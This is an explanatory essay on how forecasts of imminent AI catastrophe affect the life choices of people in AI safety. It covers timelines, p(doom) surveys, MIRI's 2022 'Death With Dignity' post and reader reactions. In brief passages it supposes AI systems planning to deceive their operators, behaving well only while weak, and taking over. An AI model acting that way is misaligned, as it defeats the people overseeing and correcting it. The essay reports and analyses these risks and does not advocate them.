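# How belief in imminent AI catastrophe affects the life choices of people in AI safety

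## What is the charge, and against whom is it made?

People in AI safety do research and campaign to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Many of them think superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task, could arrive within years, and some think it will probably kill everyone. In response, some of these people have left degree courses, stopped saving for retirement, put off having children or worked themselves to exhaustion.

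Critics see these choices as signs of a cult or, more cautiously, a high-demand group, meaning one that requires large sacrifices of time, money, relationships or independence from its members. In the strongest version of the charge, people who believe the world is about to end have little reason to invest in an ordinary future. They will give up education, savings, children, rest and peace of mind for a cause whose leaders also taught them the belief. The sacrifices then make it harder to leave, because someone who has dropped out of university and spent their savings has less to go back to and a stronger motive to go on believing.

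Leading figures in the field do talk about their own lives in these terms. Nate Soares, who runs one of its oldest research institutes, said on a podcast that he had not paid into his retirement account for a decade (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*). He put the chance "that we don't have a decade" at more than 50%.

### The AI safety community

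The AI safety community is an informal group of researchers, campaigners, funders and forum readers who work on or worry about catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps with two older movements. The rationalist community grew up around the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, a website for essays on reasoning and AI. Effective altruism tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and its members debate on their own site, the EA Forum.

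Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Its staff spent years studying how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue, in Gioino's summary, that a superintelligence built with today's methods would develop goals nobody gave it and would almost certainly end human life.

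MIRI is now a small part of the field. Other organisations include METR, which tests what AI systems can do, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how fast they will improve. The AI companies also employ safety researchers, and people move between all these organisations. Paul Christiano led research at OpenAI on alignment, the work of getting an AI to do what its makers want. He then ran AI safety at a US government institute, and now heads a nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, while sitting on OpenAI's board. Alarm is common inside the companies too. Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade".

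A charge against "the community" covers people who live very differently. A salaried researcher at Anthropic, a student who reads LessWrong at night and someone who has worked at MIRI for ten years may share a forecast and little else. Evidence about one circle in Berkeley cannot be applied to the rest without further argument.

### Timelines and p(doom)

In this dispute, a "timeline" is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People quote both as single numbers, which is misleading.

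One problem is that forecasters have different events in mind. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, separates several in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). A forecast can be of the time until a system with particular abilities exists, until it has some effect in the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, until human decisions no longer change the outcome, until AIs are visibly in charge, or until everyone is dead. Which of these matters depends on the plan. A doctorate in machine learning might become pointless when AI takes over research, even if nobody is harmed, but a pension becomes useless only if its owner dies or money stops mattering.

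Three estimates that Christiano gave in November 2026 show how widely one person's figures can differ. He saw a 1 in 3 chance that within a year, if nobody slows down, there could be a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He put the risk of an actual AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). He also thinks there is a 50% chance that things end disastrously if the companies press ahead as fast as they can, according to the summary in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). These figures are compatible because the first concerns what an AI would be able to do, the second whether a takeover happens within a year, and the third how things eventually end if the companies don't slow down.

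Even when the event is specified, one date and one percentage leave out most of what a person needs for planning. Suppose that at the end of 2026 one person gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2032, and another gives it 10% by 2032 and 50% by 2045. Both could truthfully say that they think it is coming and that they may well live to see it. But the first estimate implies a chance of about 11% a year until 2032, while the second implies under 2% a year until 2032 and a little over 4% a year after that. A six-year doctorate has a 50% chance of being finished before superintelligence arrives on the first estimate and a 90% chance on the second. A child born in 2027 turns 18 in 2045. The chance that this birthday comes before superintelligence is 50% on the second estimate and, if the yearly chance stays at 11%, about one in nine on the first.

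Differences in p(doom) can reverse the order, so that the person with the longer timeline sees the greater risk of death. Suppose the person with the short timeline thinks superintelligence, once here, has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and the person with the long timeline thinks the chance is 90%. If death follows soon after arrival, their estimates imply about a 5% chance of dying this way by 2032 for the first person and 9% for the second. By 2045, the figures are roughly 9% and 45%. The remaining probability covers futures in which superintelligence never arrives, arrives later, or changes what a degree or a pension is worth without killing anybody.

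### What forecasters expected in late 2026

The best-known forecast in the field, *AI 2027* (2025) by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a story. It describes, period by period, how AI might come to automate its own development and what might follow, with one ending in which the developers race on and another in which they slow down. The writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for such AI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not, were later because they allowed for long delays, which gave their probability distribution a long tail after 2027.

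Even so, many readers took 2027 as a predicted date. When the AI Futures Project lengthened its estimates in January 2026, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and gave 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. The project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that it was highly uncertain and "cannot confidently predict a specific year".

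Their estimated dates then moved earlier. In April Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August the group shortened its timelines slightly and estimated that real progress was 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, according to its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

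The large revision came on November 10. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and had guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was now making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly the point at which a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows down. Anyone who had made an irreversible plan based on the January figures would have had to reconsider it by winter.

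Others in and around the field changed their views less. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people now expect superintelligence that year. Karthik Tadepalli, who at first endorsed METR's findings, objects in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) that they concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines usually doubt that an AI that excels at AI research could quickly learn everything else, and METR did not study that question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts with figures that OpenAI and Google released on their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's benchmark imply that AI can handle tasks 33 times longer than those OpenAI recorded, and 41 times longer than those Google recorded.

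The doubters have a poor recent forecasting record, though. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored eighteen months of predictions, including Todd's own, and found that nearly everyone had expected slower progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, were furthest off, while the heads of AI companies expected slightly more progress than occurred. This is good evidence against dismissing short timelines out of hand, but it doesn't bear directly on whether advanced AI would kill people.

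Informed people disagree about timing, but less than the tone of the debate would suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil, who has longer timelines, discussed whether AI more competent than any human expert will exist before 2029. Erdil put the chance at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%, and they agreed that this was not a huge difference. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted them, expects superintelligence by 2030, a view that *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) defends at length.

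A broader panel expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an April and May survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. The institute defined AGI as affordable AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals on nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the expert's median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier, which makes the overall chance by 2039 roughly one in five. The panel answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and the experts' nearer forecasts already looked low. They expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. Before the survey closed,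 a model had already passed the three-hour mark.

The forecasts differ far more on the risk of mass death. In May and June the same panel estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for slow progress, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) provides the overall expert figures below and those from a group of four leading AI models.

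| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| AI models, median | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%. Soares puts it above 50% within one decade. That is more than 25 times the panel's overall figure for 2050, although the panel was judging a lesser disaster over a longer period. Expecting powerful AI sooner explains only part of the gap, since experts who assume that AI will match the best humans by 2030 still put the chance of that lesser disaster at only 5% by 2050. Soares and the panel disagree mostly about what powerful AI will do once it exists.

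### Four claims inside the charge

The accusation of cult-like behaviour combines four claims that each need their own evidence, but people on both sides use evidence about one claim to argue about another. For example, critics cite a missed forecast as evidence that the group manipulates its members, and defenders respond to concerns about burnout by citing the abilities of the latest AI model.

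One charge is that the belief is false. Only arguments and evidence about AI can settle that, not how believers live. A substantial chance of superintelligence within a few years is a respectable forecast, though informed people disagree about it. The view that we will probably die from AI within ten years is much more extreme, even among people who study the risk.

Another charge is that the rhetoric is harmful. This charge doesn't depend on whether the forecast is true, because even a true forecast can be worded in a way that drives people to despair. Testing it requires evidence of what readers felt and did afterwards, and of whether the same forecast in calmer words would have affected them differently. Critics cite in particular Yudkowsky's April 2022 LessWrong post, whose title announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy.

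A separate claim is that the choices are unwise even if the belief is true. Each choice has to be judged individually, because a missed pension payment, a postponed child and an abandoned degree differ in how much a person loses and how easily they can undo the decision. Someone who forecasts a 55% chance of doom within a decade still has, by that forecast, a 45% chance of living with the consequences of a bad decision.

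The last claim is that the group presses people into these choices. The label "high-demand" depends on this claim, since such a group by definition requires the sacrifice. The evidence would have to show pressure, such as leaders telling members to drop out or stop saving, friends and employers penalising those who decline, or serious consequences for anyone who changes their mind and leaves. The sacrifices alone are not enough, because junior doctors and founders of companies also give up sleep, money and years, often for a cause they believe in.

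## What did MIRI's 2022 "death with dignity" post say?

On April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky published an essay on LessWrong titled *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*. It is his own advice on how to keep working on AI alignment when you expect the work to fail. Despite the title, MIRI had adopted no such strategy.

Yudkowsky argues that researchers will almost certainly not solve alignment in time, and that people work badly towards a goal they expect to miss. He therefore says they should aim for something they can still achieve, which he calls dignity and measures by humanity's log odds of survival.

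### The forecast and the change of goal

Yudkowsky begins by saying that MIRI had not solved alignment and that Christiano's proposals had no chance of working before DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, destroyed the world. He thought Chris Olah's research into what goes on inside neural networks would, at best, let somebody at DeepMind warn that a system might be planning to deceive its operators. He expected the managers to carry on anyway, because nobody would be certain, competitors would be close behind and nobody would know how to build a safe system instead. If DeepMind and Anthropic did stop, he expected Facebook's researchers to destroy the world perhaps a year later.

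The essay contains little technical argument for any of this. It puts humanity's chance of survival at "0%", shorthand for a very small number.

Yudkowsky worried that people would stop trying once they saw that doubling a very small chance of survival leaves it very small. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a restatement by another forum user, describes what that might look like. Someone who cares about human survival but sees no decent way to secure it may lie in bed depressed or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. They could try to change their psychology, but people rarely manage that. If they talked themselves into hope, they would draw further conclusions from the false belief and make bad predictions about AI and bad decisions. Yudkowsky proposes that they keep the belief and change their goal.

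In Yudkowsky's examples, humanity dies with more dignity if someone warned the managers of the fatal project than if nobody saw the danger, and with more still if the leading companies listened and stopped. The same efforts would help if alignment proved easier than he forecast, because people with a plan and an accurate picture of the situation could take advantage of it. He admits to this hope but warns readers not to rely on it, because surprises in a hard engineering project usually make things worse.

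Yudkowsky offers no evidence that people work better when aiming for dignity than when aiming for survival. One reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, accepts his forecast and objective for the sake of argument, but calls the phrase "demotivating and depressing".

### Dignity as log odds

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or p/(1 − p). A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, and a 2% chance means odds of 1 to 49. The base-2 logarithm of the odds gives a scale measured in bits, on which every doubling of the odds adds one bit. If a project raises the chance of survival from p to q, its gain in bits is

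log₂[q/(1 − q)] − log₂[p/(1 − p)].

| Chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.001% to 0.002% | 0.001 | 1.00 |
| From 1% to 2% | 1 | 1.01 |
| From 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.06 |
| From 50% to 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.00 |

Yudkowsky jokes that a project earns one bit of dignity by doubling humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%". On his scale, raising that chance from 1% to 2% is a gain nearly 18 times as large as raising it from 50% to 51%, though with eight billion people alive, each would save 80 million lives on average.

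Yudkowsky chose a log-odds scale because he pictures the chance of success as an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat when the situation is hopeless, steep around 50%, and flat again when success is almost certain. Progress at the bottom barely changes the probability, so it feels worthless. In log odds, the curve becomes a straight line, so equal steps count equally wherever they start. The steps also add up, and seven projects that each double the odds would raise a 1% chance of survival to about 56%. Yudkowsky agrees that enough doublings would save everyone, but he expects only a handful, along with bad news that lowers the odds.

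For most decisions, measuring dignity in log odds only changes how large a gain feels, because the plan with the best overall chance of survival also has the best log odds. The choice can change if someone scores each possible result of a gamble separately and averages the scores. Suppose a safe plan gives a 2% chance of survival, while a risky one gives either 5% or 0.1%, with equal probability. The risky plan gives a better overall chance, 2.55%, but its average score is about 1.5 bits lower than the safe plan's. Someone who counted dignity points this way could therefore choose the safe plan, even though it is more likely to end in extinction.

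Yudkowsky also did not use the scale to decide how hard to work. He writes that he fought hardest when he thought the chance of survival was around 50%, burned himself out to some degree, and was now trying a little less hard. That makes sense for someone who cares about probability, since doubling the odds of survival adds almost 17 percentage points at 50% but only about one at 1%. A more hopeful forecast can therefore justify more effort. *Success without dignity*, a reply to the post, denies that humanity is "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve" and places it where extra effort does the most good.

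### The questions and answers

Much of the essay is a dialogue with an imagined reader, who first asks whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight. Yudkowsky calls this ridiculous, because giving up would not improve humanity's odds of survival.

The reader then proposes acting as if a clever scheme will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it can't. Yudkowsky objects that people who reason this way seldom stop at one convenient assumption. They assume away the next unwelcome fact too, and are soon planning for a world that has almost no chance of being real. If three independent assumptions each have a 10% chance of being true, there is only a 0.1% chance that all three are. He also thinks any good news will probably come from somewhere nobody chose in advance. People who have committed entirely to one scheme will be badly placed to use that news, and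 will have taken money and talent from more realistic work.

Yudkowsky rejects desperate and unethical schemes just as firmly. When the reader suggests lying about how much hope there is in order to raise money, he replies that supporters who have lost touch with reality can't help when a real opportunity appears, and would have no reason to believe the person who misled them. He thinks extreme and unethical plans to save the world don't work in practice, and writes, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He stops short of an absolute prohibition, allowing that there might be something to argue about if such an act really would save the world, so his restraint depends largely on his prediction that it never would. When the reader says that some of his fans seem less safe to be around, he answers that he failed to teach them what he knows.

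One exchange bears on the charge that the rhetoric is harmful. The reader asks whether it is unwise to speak so plainly when "fools may be driven to desperation". Yudkowsky says he had tried for a while not to panic people, and it hadn't particularly worked. He accepts that some readers may do unhelpful things, but still thinks humanity comes closer to surviving if people can discuss the danger openly. He foresaw the harm that critics describe and thought open discussion was worth it, but he didn't try to estimate how large the harm would be.

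At the end of the dialogue, the reader asks whether all this is just an April Fool's joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" and then calls it a preview of what he might need to say later. When the reader asks how to decide which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true and consider nothing else. For readers who would rather be told what to believe, he mentions the many serious people who think AGI is thirty years away, and says that anyone moved by this will be happier and more productive believing them. He is being sarcastic about people who defer to respectable opinion. Only the title and the April Fool's answer were jokes, although readers argued over how much of the essay was sincere.

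### What the essay advises about private life

Yudkowsky gives little personal advice in the essay, and he doesn't tell readers to leave university, stop saving, forgo children or work themselves to exhaustion. He says people who need to break down should do it in their bedroom or with a trusted friend, so that outsiders don't associate the forecast with people who can't control their emotions. He also says that he can be a little kind to himself, since the world is ending and he can't stop it. But he describes his earlier overwork as a deliberate choice that he doesn't regret, which a young reader could take as encouragement to do the same.

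Yudkowsky tells readers to go on living in the world they believe is real. A reader who believes that survival is almost impossible may wonder whether to save for retirement. The essay cannot settle that question, because it gives no date for the catastrophe.

### Before and after the essay

Yudkowsky had already talked about dying with dignity in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a September 2021 group chat that MIRI published that November. Asked what researchers should work on, he said he didn't know. He thought the situation looked "incredibly grim" and saw no way to fix it through hard work alone. He said they could only hope for a "miracle", meaning that his understanding of the problem was wrong in some helpful way. To prepare for one, he suggested "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where "mainline" meant the course he expected events to take.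 The April essay added the unit of measurement, the emotional advice and the alarming title.

The chat introduced a long series of debates between MIRI and researchers from other organisations. Christiano, for example, argued that AI's impact would grow gradually and predictably, while Yudkowsky expected a sudden advance to systems that could save or destroy the world. The last instalment, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022), appeared on March 2, a month before the essay. Readers who started with the essay saw Yudkowsky's conclusion without the other researchers' objections.

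Yudkowsky set out his technical reasons that June in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points. The main one is that scientists usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, but the first serious failure with a sufficiently powerful AI would kill everyone. Developers can test weaker systems safely, but a system that behaves well while weak may not do so once it becomes powerful. A careful company could not prevent the disaster by holding back, because he expected several others to be able to destroy the world within two years of the leader gaining that ability.

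Yudkowsky would have accepted a useful, powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build a safe superintelligence in about six months, but that humanity lacked time and the chance to try again. He still used the April post's language of dignity, writing that publishing a badly organised list was "marginally more dignified" than publishing nothing.

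### MIRI turns to the public

MIRI had already been losing faith in its own research. In December 2020 Soares wrote that the programme it began in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky also saw little promise in stirring up public fear of AI research as an alternative. When someone asked about this in the 2021 chat, he wondered what a delay of three months or two years would achieve if everyone died at the end. He thought officials might use the fear to justify building a powerful AI of their own first.

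By 2023 MIRI had changed its mind. In January 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained why in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. ChatGPT had made the subject familiar, and leading scientists and the heads of AI companies had publicly compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide halt to large new training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon wrote that policy and public communication would now probably take priority over research. The update also records a dissenting view within MIRI that research was still its greater strength.

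MIRI's staff were still pessimistic. In a poll that autumn, the median researcher there expected AGI in nine years. Bourgon described the outlook as "a little less bleak" than a year earlier, and wrote that policy work was very unlikely to save humanity but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed. This follows the 2022 essay's reasoning, which was to choose the best of several poor chances and work on it, but leaves out the talk of dying. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the organisation had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an agreement between governments. In May MIRI stated that its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

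*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took this message to a general audience in September 2025. MIRI (2025) reports that the book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list, and that some reviewers called it essential while others dismissed it. MIRI's staff also drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence.

The book's title makes catastrophe conditional on someone building superintelligence. In the 2022 essay, Yudkowsky took it for granted that somebody would, and he called survival unattainable. The book says, "The default outcome is lethal, but the situation is not hopeless", because governments can still prevent anyone from building it. Critics who quote the essay as MIRI's current position are right about how dangerous its leaders think superintelligence would be, but they miss this change. MIRI has continued to hold that catastrophe can be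 prevented. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) says that, of the scenarios its researchers examined, only a global halt avoids an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. Later in 2026, MIRI gave away 1,000 electronic copies of the book "in celebration of still being alive and fighting".

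## How did the community receive the 2022 post?

Yudkowsky's essay drew more than 500 comments on LessWrong. Some readers couldn't tell whether he was serious. Others believed he was and objected to the essay's tone, its forecast, or its effect on readers. Many thanked him.

The thread records people's reactions in their own words, often written within days of the post. We can't tell from it how common each reaction was, because readers who weren't much affected had no reason to comment, and some who took it hardest may have kept quiet.

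Votes are also hard to interpret. One reader said that seeing the essay so strongly upvoted "makes me feel like I'm going crazy", and asked people to explain their votes. About a dozen did. Some thought the essay was true, and others wanted to reward frankness, including one who put the chance of success at about 30%. One person upvoted largely because they had read a private draft of what became *AGI Ruin*. Another wished they could give Yudkowsky a hug. Another wrote that they expected whatever he and MIRI expected, because the reasoning had seemed so good whenever they examined it. Critics of the community worry about this kind of deference, but it was only one of many reasons people gave.

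### Was it a joke?

One reader objected to the April Fool's answers at the end of the essay, arguing that if Yudkowsky already thought things were so desperate, it was a lie to call the essay a preview of what he might say later. Yudkowsky replied that lies are meant to deceive, and that he would deceive nobody by saying he was a teapot. The reader asked what everybody was supposed to know in this case. That was a fair question, since people in the thread were still asking which parts he meant. Another commenter suggested, more kindly, that Yudkowsky wanted to leave an excuse for people who would rather dismiss the forecast than live with it.

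Rob Bensinger, who ran MIRI's communications, posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares had endorsed. He wrote that the essay honestly stated Yudkowsky's views, apart from the title and the April Fool's answer. He then listed things readers might think MIRI had decided and marked each as true or false.

Bensinger said that much of MIRI's research leadership did think success very unlikely and would plan accordingly, and that this was not very different from the past. According to the Financial Times, Soares saw only a 5% chance in 2014 of building sufficient safeguards into advanced AI.

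Not everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%. Bensinger had surveyed the team a year earlier, and the five who replied put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, and it would not require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity. Bensinger had complained about the title before publication, but preferred an essay with a bad title to no essay.

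Five replies is a small sample, and Bensinger was speaking for his employer. Still, someone could evidently work at MIRI and believe the chance of survival was one in three, much higher than Yudkowsky's "0%".

### Dignity or "outs"?

Many readers who accepted that the situation was bad disliked the advice. A prominent comment said, in ruder words, that adopting dignity as a goal was emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and that the commenter would not fight as hard for it. Another proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, saying this would make the essay more motivating and no less accurate. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues replied that people who refuse to consider defeat may lose touch with reality, while people who aim to die well may lose the will to work. The colleague advised readers to try both attitudes and keep whichever helped.

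Jeffrey Ladish developed the objection in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, which he wrote after discussing the essay with two friends. An "out" is a card that would rescue a losing player. Suppose a player will lose next turn unless they draw one of two winning cards from the 30 left in the deck. The chance is only 1 in 15, but a cautious move that limits the damage would only lead to the same loss, so it makes sense for the player to prepare for those two cards and hope to draw one.

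Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a better name. When he searched online for "dying with dignity", the first results were about terminally ill people choosing to end their lives, and he didn't want to feel like a patient accepting death. He wanted to keep hoping while being honest about the odds.

The two phrases can lead people to plan differently. Someone playing to their outs looks for a route to victory and works backwards from it. For Ladish, that meant searching for alignment methods that might work, exceptionally talented researchers, and policies that would provide more time. Someone who thinks in terms of dignity can compare two plans by asking which is saner and more careful, even when neither seems to lead to success. A commenter compared this to tidying up a program when you don't know where the bugs are.

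The main objection to *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* was that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. People who bet on the one way they can think of may ruin others they haven't noticed. This objection resembles Yudkowsky's warning about assuming convenient facts. Ladish told readers to heed that warning, but also thought it legitimate to work on one necessary part of a plan when the other parts would probably fail. That is different from assuming the other parts will succeed, though a desperate person could easily confuse the two.

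Another objection, more relevant to private life, is that "play to your outs" encourages people to find the best chance available without asking whether it is good enough to justify the sacrifice. In a card game, all losses are usually equal, so a losing player may as well give up everything for a slim chance of winning. Outside the game, people have other things to lose. One commenter argued that an action that improves humanity's chances by 2 percentage points may be worth a lot of pain, but one that improves them by 0.02 points may not.

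In his own thread, Yudkowsky argued against a desperate plan from a reader who wrote that "A cornered rat should always fight". The reader suggested a propaganda campaign to make people shun AI research and stop producing advanced chips. When asked about the odds, the reader admitted they were low, then imagined researchers with access to methamphetamine and LSD, and electrodes wired to their brains' pleasure centres. Yudkowsky asked whether the plan was to do the bad thing even though everybody would almost certainly die anyway if it worked. He told the reader to step back and not damage the reputations of people who were gathering resources and watching for real opportunities.

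Commenters on Ladish's post also worried about dangerous plans. One expected the post to help a large majority of its readers, but pointed out that damaging the world is much easier than saving it, so a few people drawn to dangerous plans could outweigh many drawn to good ones. Ladish answered that people with destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, and gave the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo as an example. Aum is an awkward example for his argument, since its members killed more than a dozen people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

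### Readers in distress

One reader wrote that "this post literally brought me to tears" and asked for guidance on coping with the idea that humanity is doomed. The reader admitted to knowing little about AI researchers' mental states, but guessed that the subject was hurting between 10% and 40% of them "pretty badly" and argued that helping them would improve their work as well as their lives. The reader also suspected that good guidance would be too hard to produce to justify much effort.

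A climate activist disagreed about the difficulty, replying that climate groups had seen despair paralyse their members and had responded with training, events and changes to how they worked. According to the activist, these groups asked people which tasks energised them and which wore them down, and planned work that a person could keep up for ten years. They had also found that people didn't need to be optimistic to have the kind of hope that makes them act. If that is right, an organisation can look after people who believe its forecast without softening it.

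Other readers' reactions varied widely. One said they were going out drinking, and someone replied that feeling terrible was understandable but drinking until the end of the world was probably a bad plan. Another wondered whether to live entirely for pleasure. One reader sent the essay to their elderly father, who answered that no one gets out alive and recommended prayer, which helped. At least one reader felt calmer because the essay was frank. Another commenter had heard from three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to stop thinking about it.

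These accounts are good evidence that the essay upset some people, but they don't show how much of the distress came from Yudkowsky's wording. A calmer essay with the same forecast might also have made the first reader cry. Ladish's reaction is better evidence about the wording, because he assumed the forecast for the sake of argument and still found the phrase depressing. He also reported that a leading alignment researcher had lost some motivation because of Yudkowsky's constant message that every plan would fail. Ladish believed the effect was real but didn't know how large it was.

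Some readers blamed MIRI's leaders for handling this badly. One, who had strongly downvoted the essay, suspected that the April date gave Yudkowsky a way to deny extreme claims he had done little to support. This reader argued that the leaders had not adequately addressed how months of such statements had affected the communities that supported MIRI, and that they owed those communities an explanation of what MIRI would now do differently.

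Bensinger's clarification partly satisfied the critic. But Bensinger also worried that people would hold pessimists to a higher standard than optimists, and would start to censor themselves. The critic denied wanting that. The critic objected that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme estimate without explaining what had changed his mind, and had dismissed most other researchers' approaches without telling them what to do instead, leaving some people feeling "hung out to dry".

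Bensinger then suggested that people try new approaches to alignment, especially ways of understanding what AI models are doing, or build research teams that would be ready if a promising method turned up. They could also help others in AI understand the danger and try to resolve the field's major disagreements. These suggestions were reasonable, but they would have helped readers more if they had been published with the essay.

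Other forum members wrote about coping. *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* appeared on April 13, 2022, twelve days after Yudkowsky's essay. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, a compilation of resources, appeared on LessWrong in May 2023. Both posts linked to *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* and received around 250 points each from readers' votes. Readers clearly wanted such help, although the votes don't show whether it worked.

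People were still writing about the subject years later, and another collection of approaches to confronting doom appeared in April 2025. In one later essay, a new parent writes of their daughter, "I don't know that she even gets an adolescence." The essay separates the questions of what to believe, what to do and what to think about, so someone can accept a grim forecast without having to dwell on it all day.

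### The forecast and the arithmetic

Christiano, whose proposals the essay had dismissed as hopeless, replied that he disagreed with most of its factual claims and disliked most of its words. But he liked the idea of measuring progress in log odds of survival. In his example, Yudkowsky puts the risk of doom at 99%, Christiano puts it at 20%, and researchers then solve an important problem. Yudkowsky's figure might fall to 98% and Christiano's to 10%. The second drop is ten times as large in percentage points, but each adds a little over one bit to the log odds.

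Optimists and pessimists can therefore agree on which work is useful while disagreeing about how things will probably end. Another commenter compared them to two survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that land lies to the west. One thinks it is a few miles away and the other a thousand, but both should swim west. The comparison works much less well for planning a life than for choosing research projects, because the two swimmers would have different reasons for saving their strength, just as people who put the risk of catastrophe at 20% and at 99% would have different reasons for paying into a pension.

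Averaging log-odds scores can favour the worse of two plans, and another reader pointed out that it can also penalise learning. If humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, finding out which would lower the score by about 0.8 bits on average, even though the knowledge itself harms nobody. Anyone maximising their expected score would therefore prefer not to know, which is absurd given that the essay is about facing the truth.

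Yudkowsky answered that dignity was a guide for the short term. He compared it to gambling when you expect to bet again. A sensible gambler stakes only part of their money each time, and turns down a bet with a 51% chance of doubling everything and a 49% chance of bankruptcy. In the long term, he wrote, you play for the probability of survival itself. One reader called this very clarifying and thought it should perhaps have been in the post.

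Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate at MIRI, was more hopeful for technical reasons. Kosoy suspected that AI still lacked some essential ingredients and that progress might even stall for a while. Kosoy also expected researchers to have a fairly good theory of deep learning, the method behind modern AI, within about ten years. Progress hasn't stalled, but more than five years remain for the second prediction to come true.

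*AGI Ruin* uses an example from the history of neural networks to explain why Yudkowsky doubted that understanding would come in time. For decades, most networks used the sigmoid, a complicated mathematical function that passes information badly through many layers. A much simpler function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, works far better, but researchers took decades to discover and adopt it. Yudkowsky expected people to face their first dangerous AI with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids. The history supports his claim that simple solutions can take a long time to find, but it doesn't show that researchers will have only one chance to find them, which is the more disputed part of his case.

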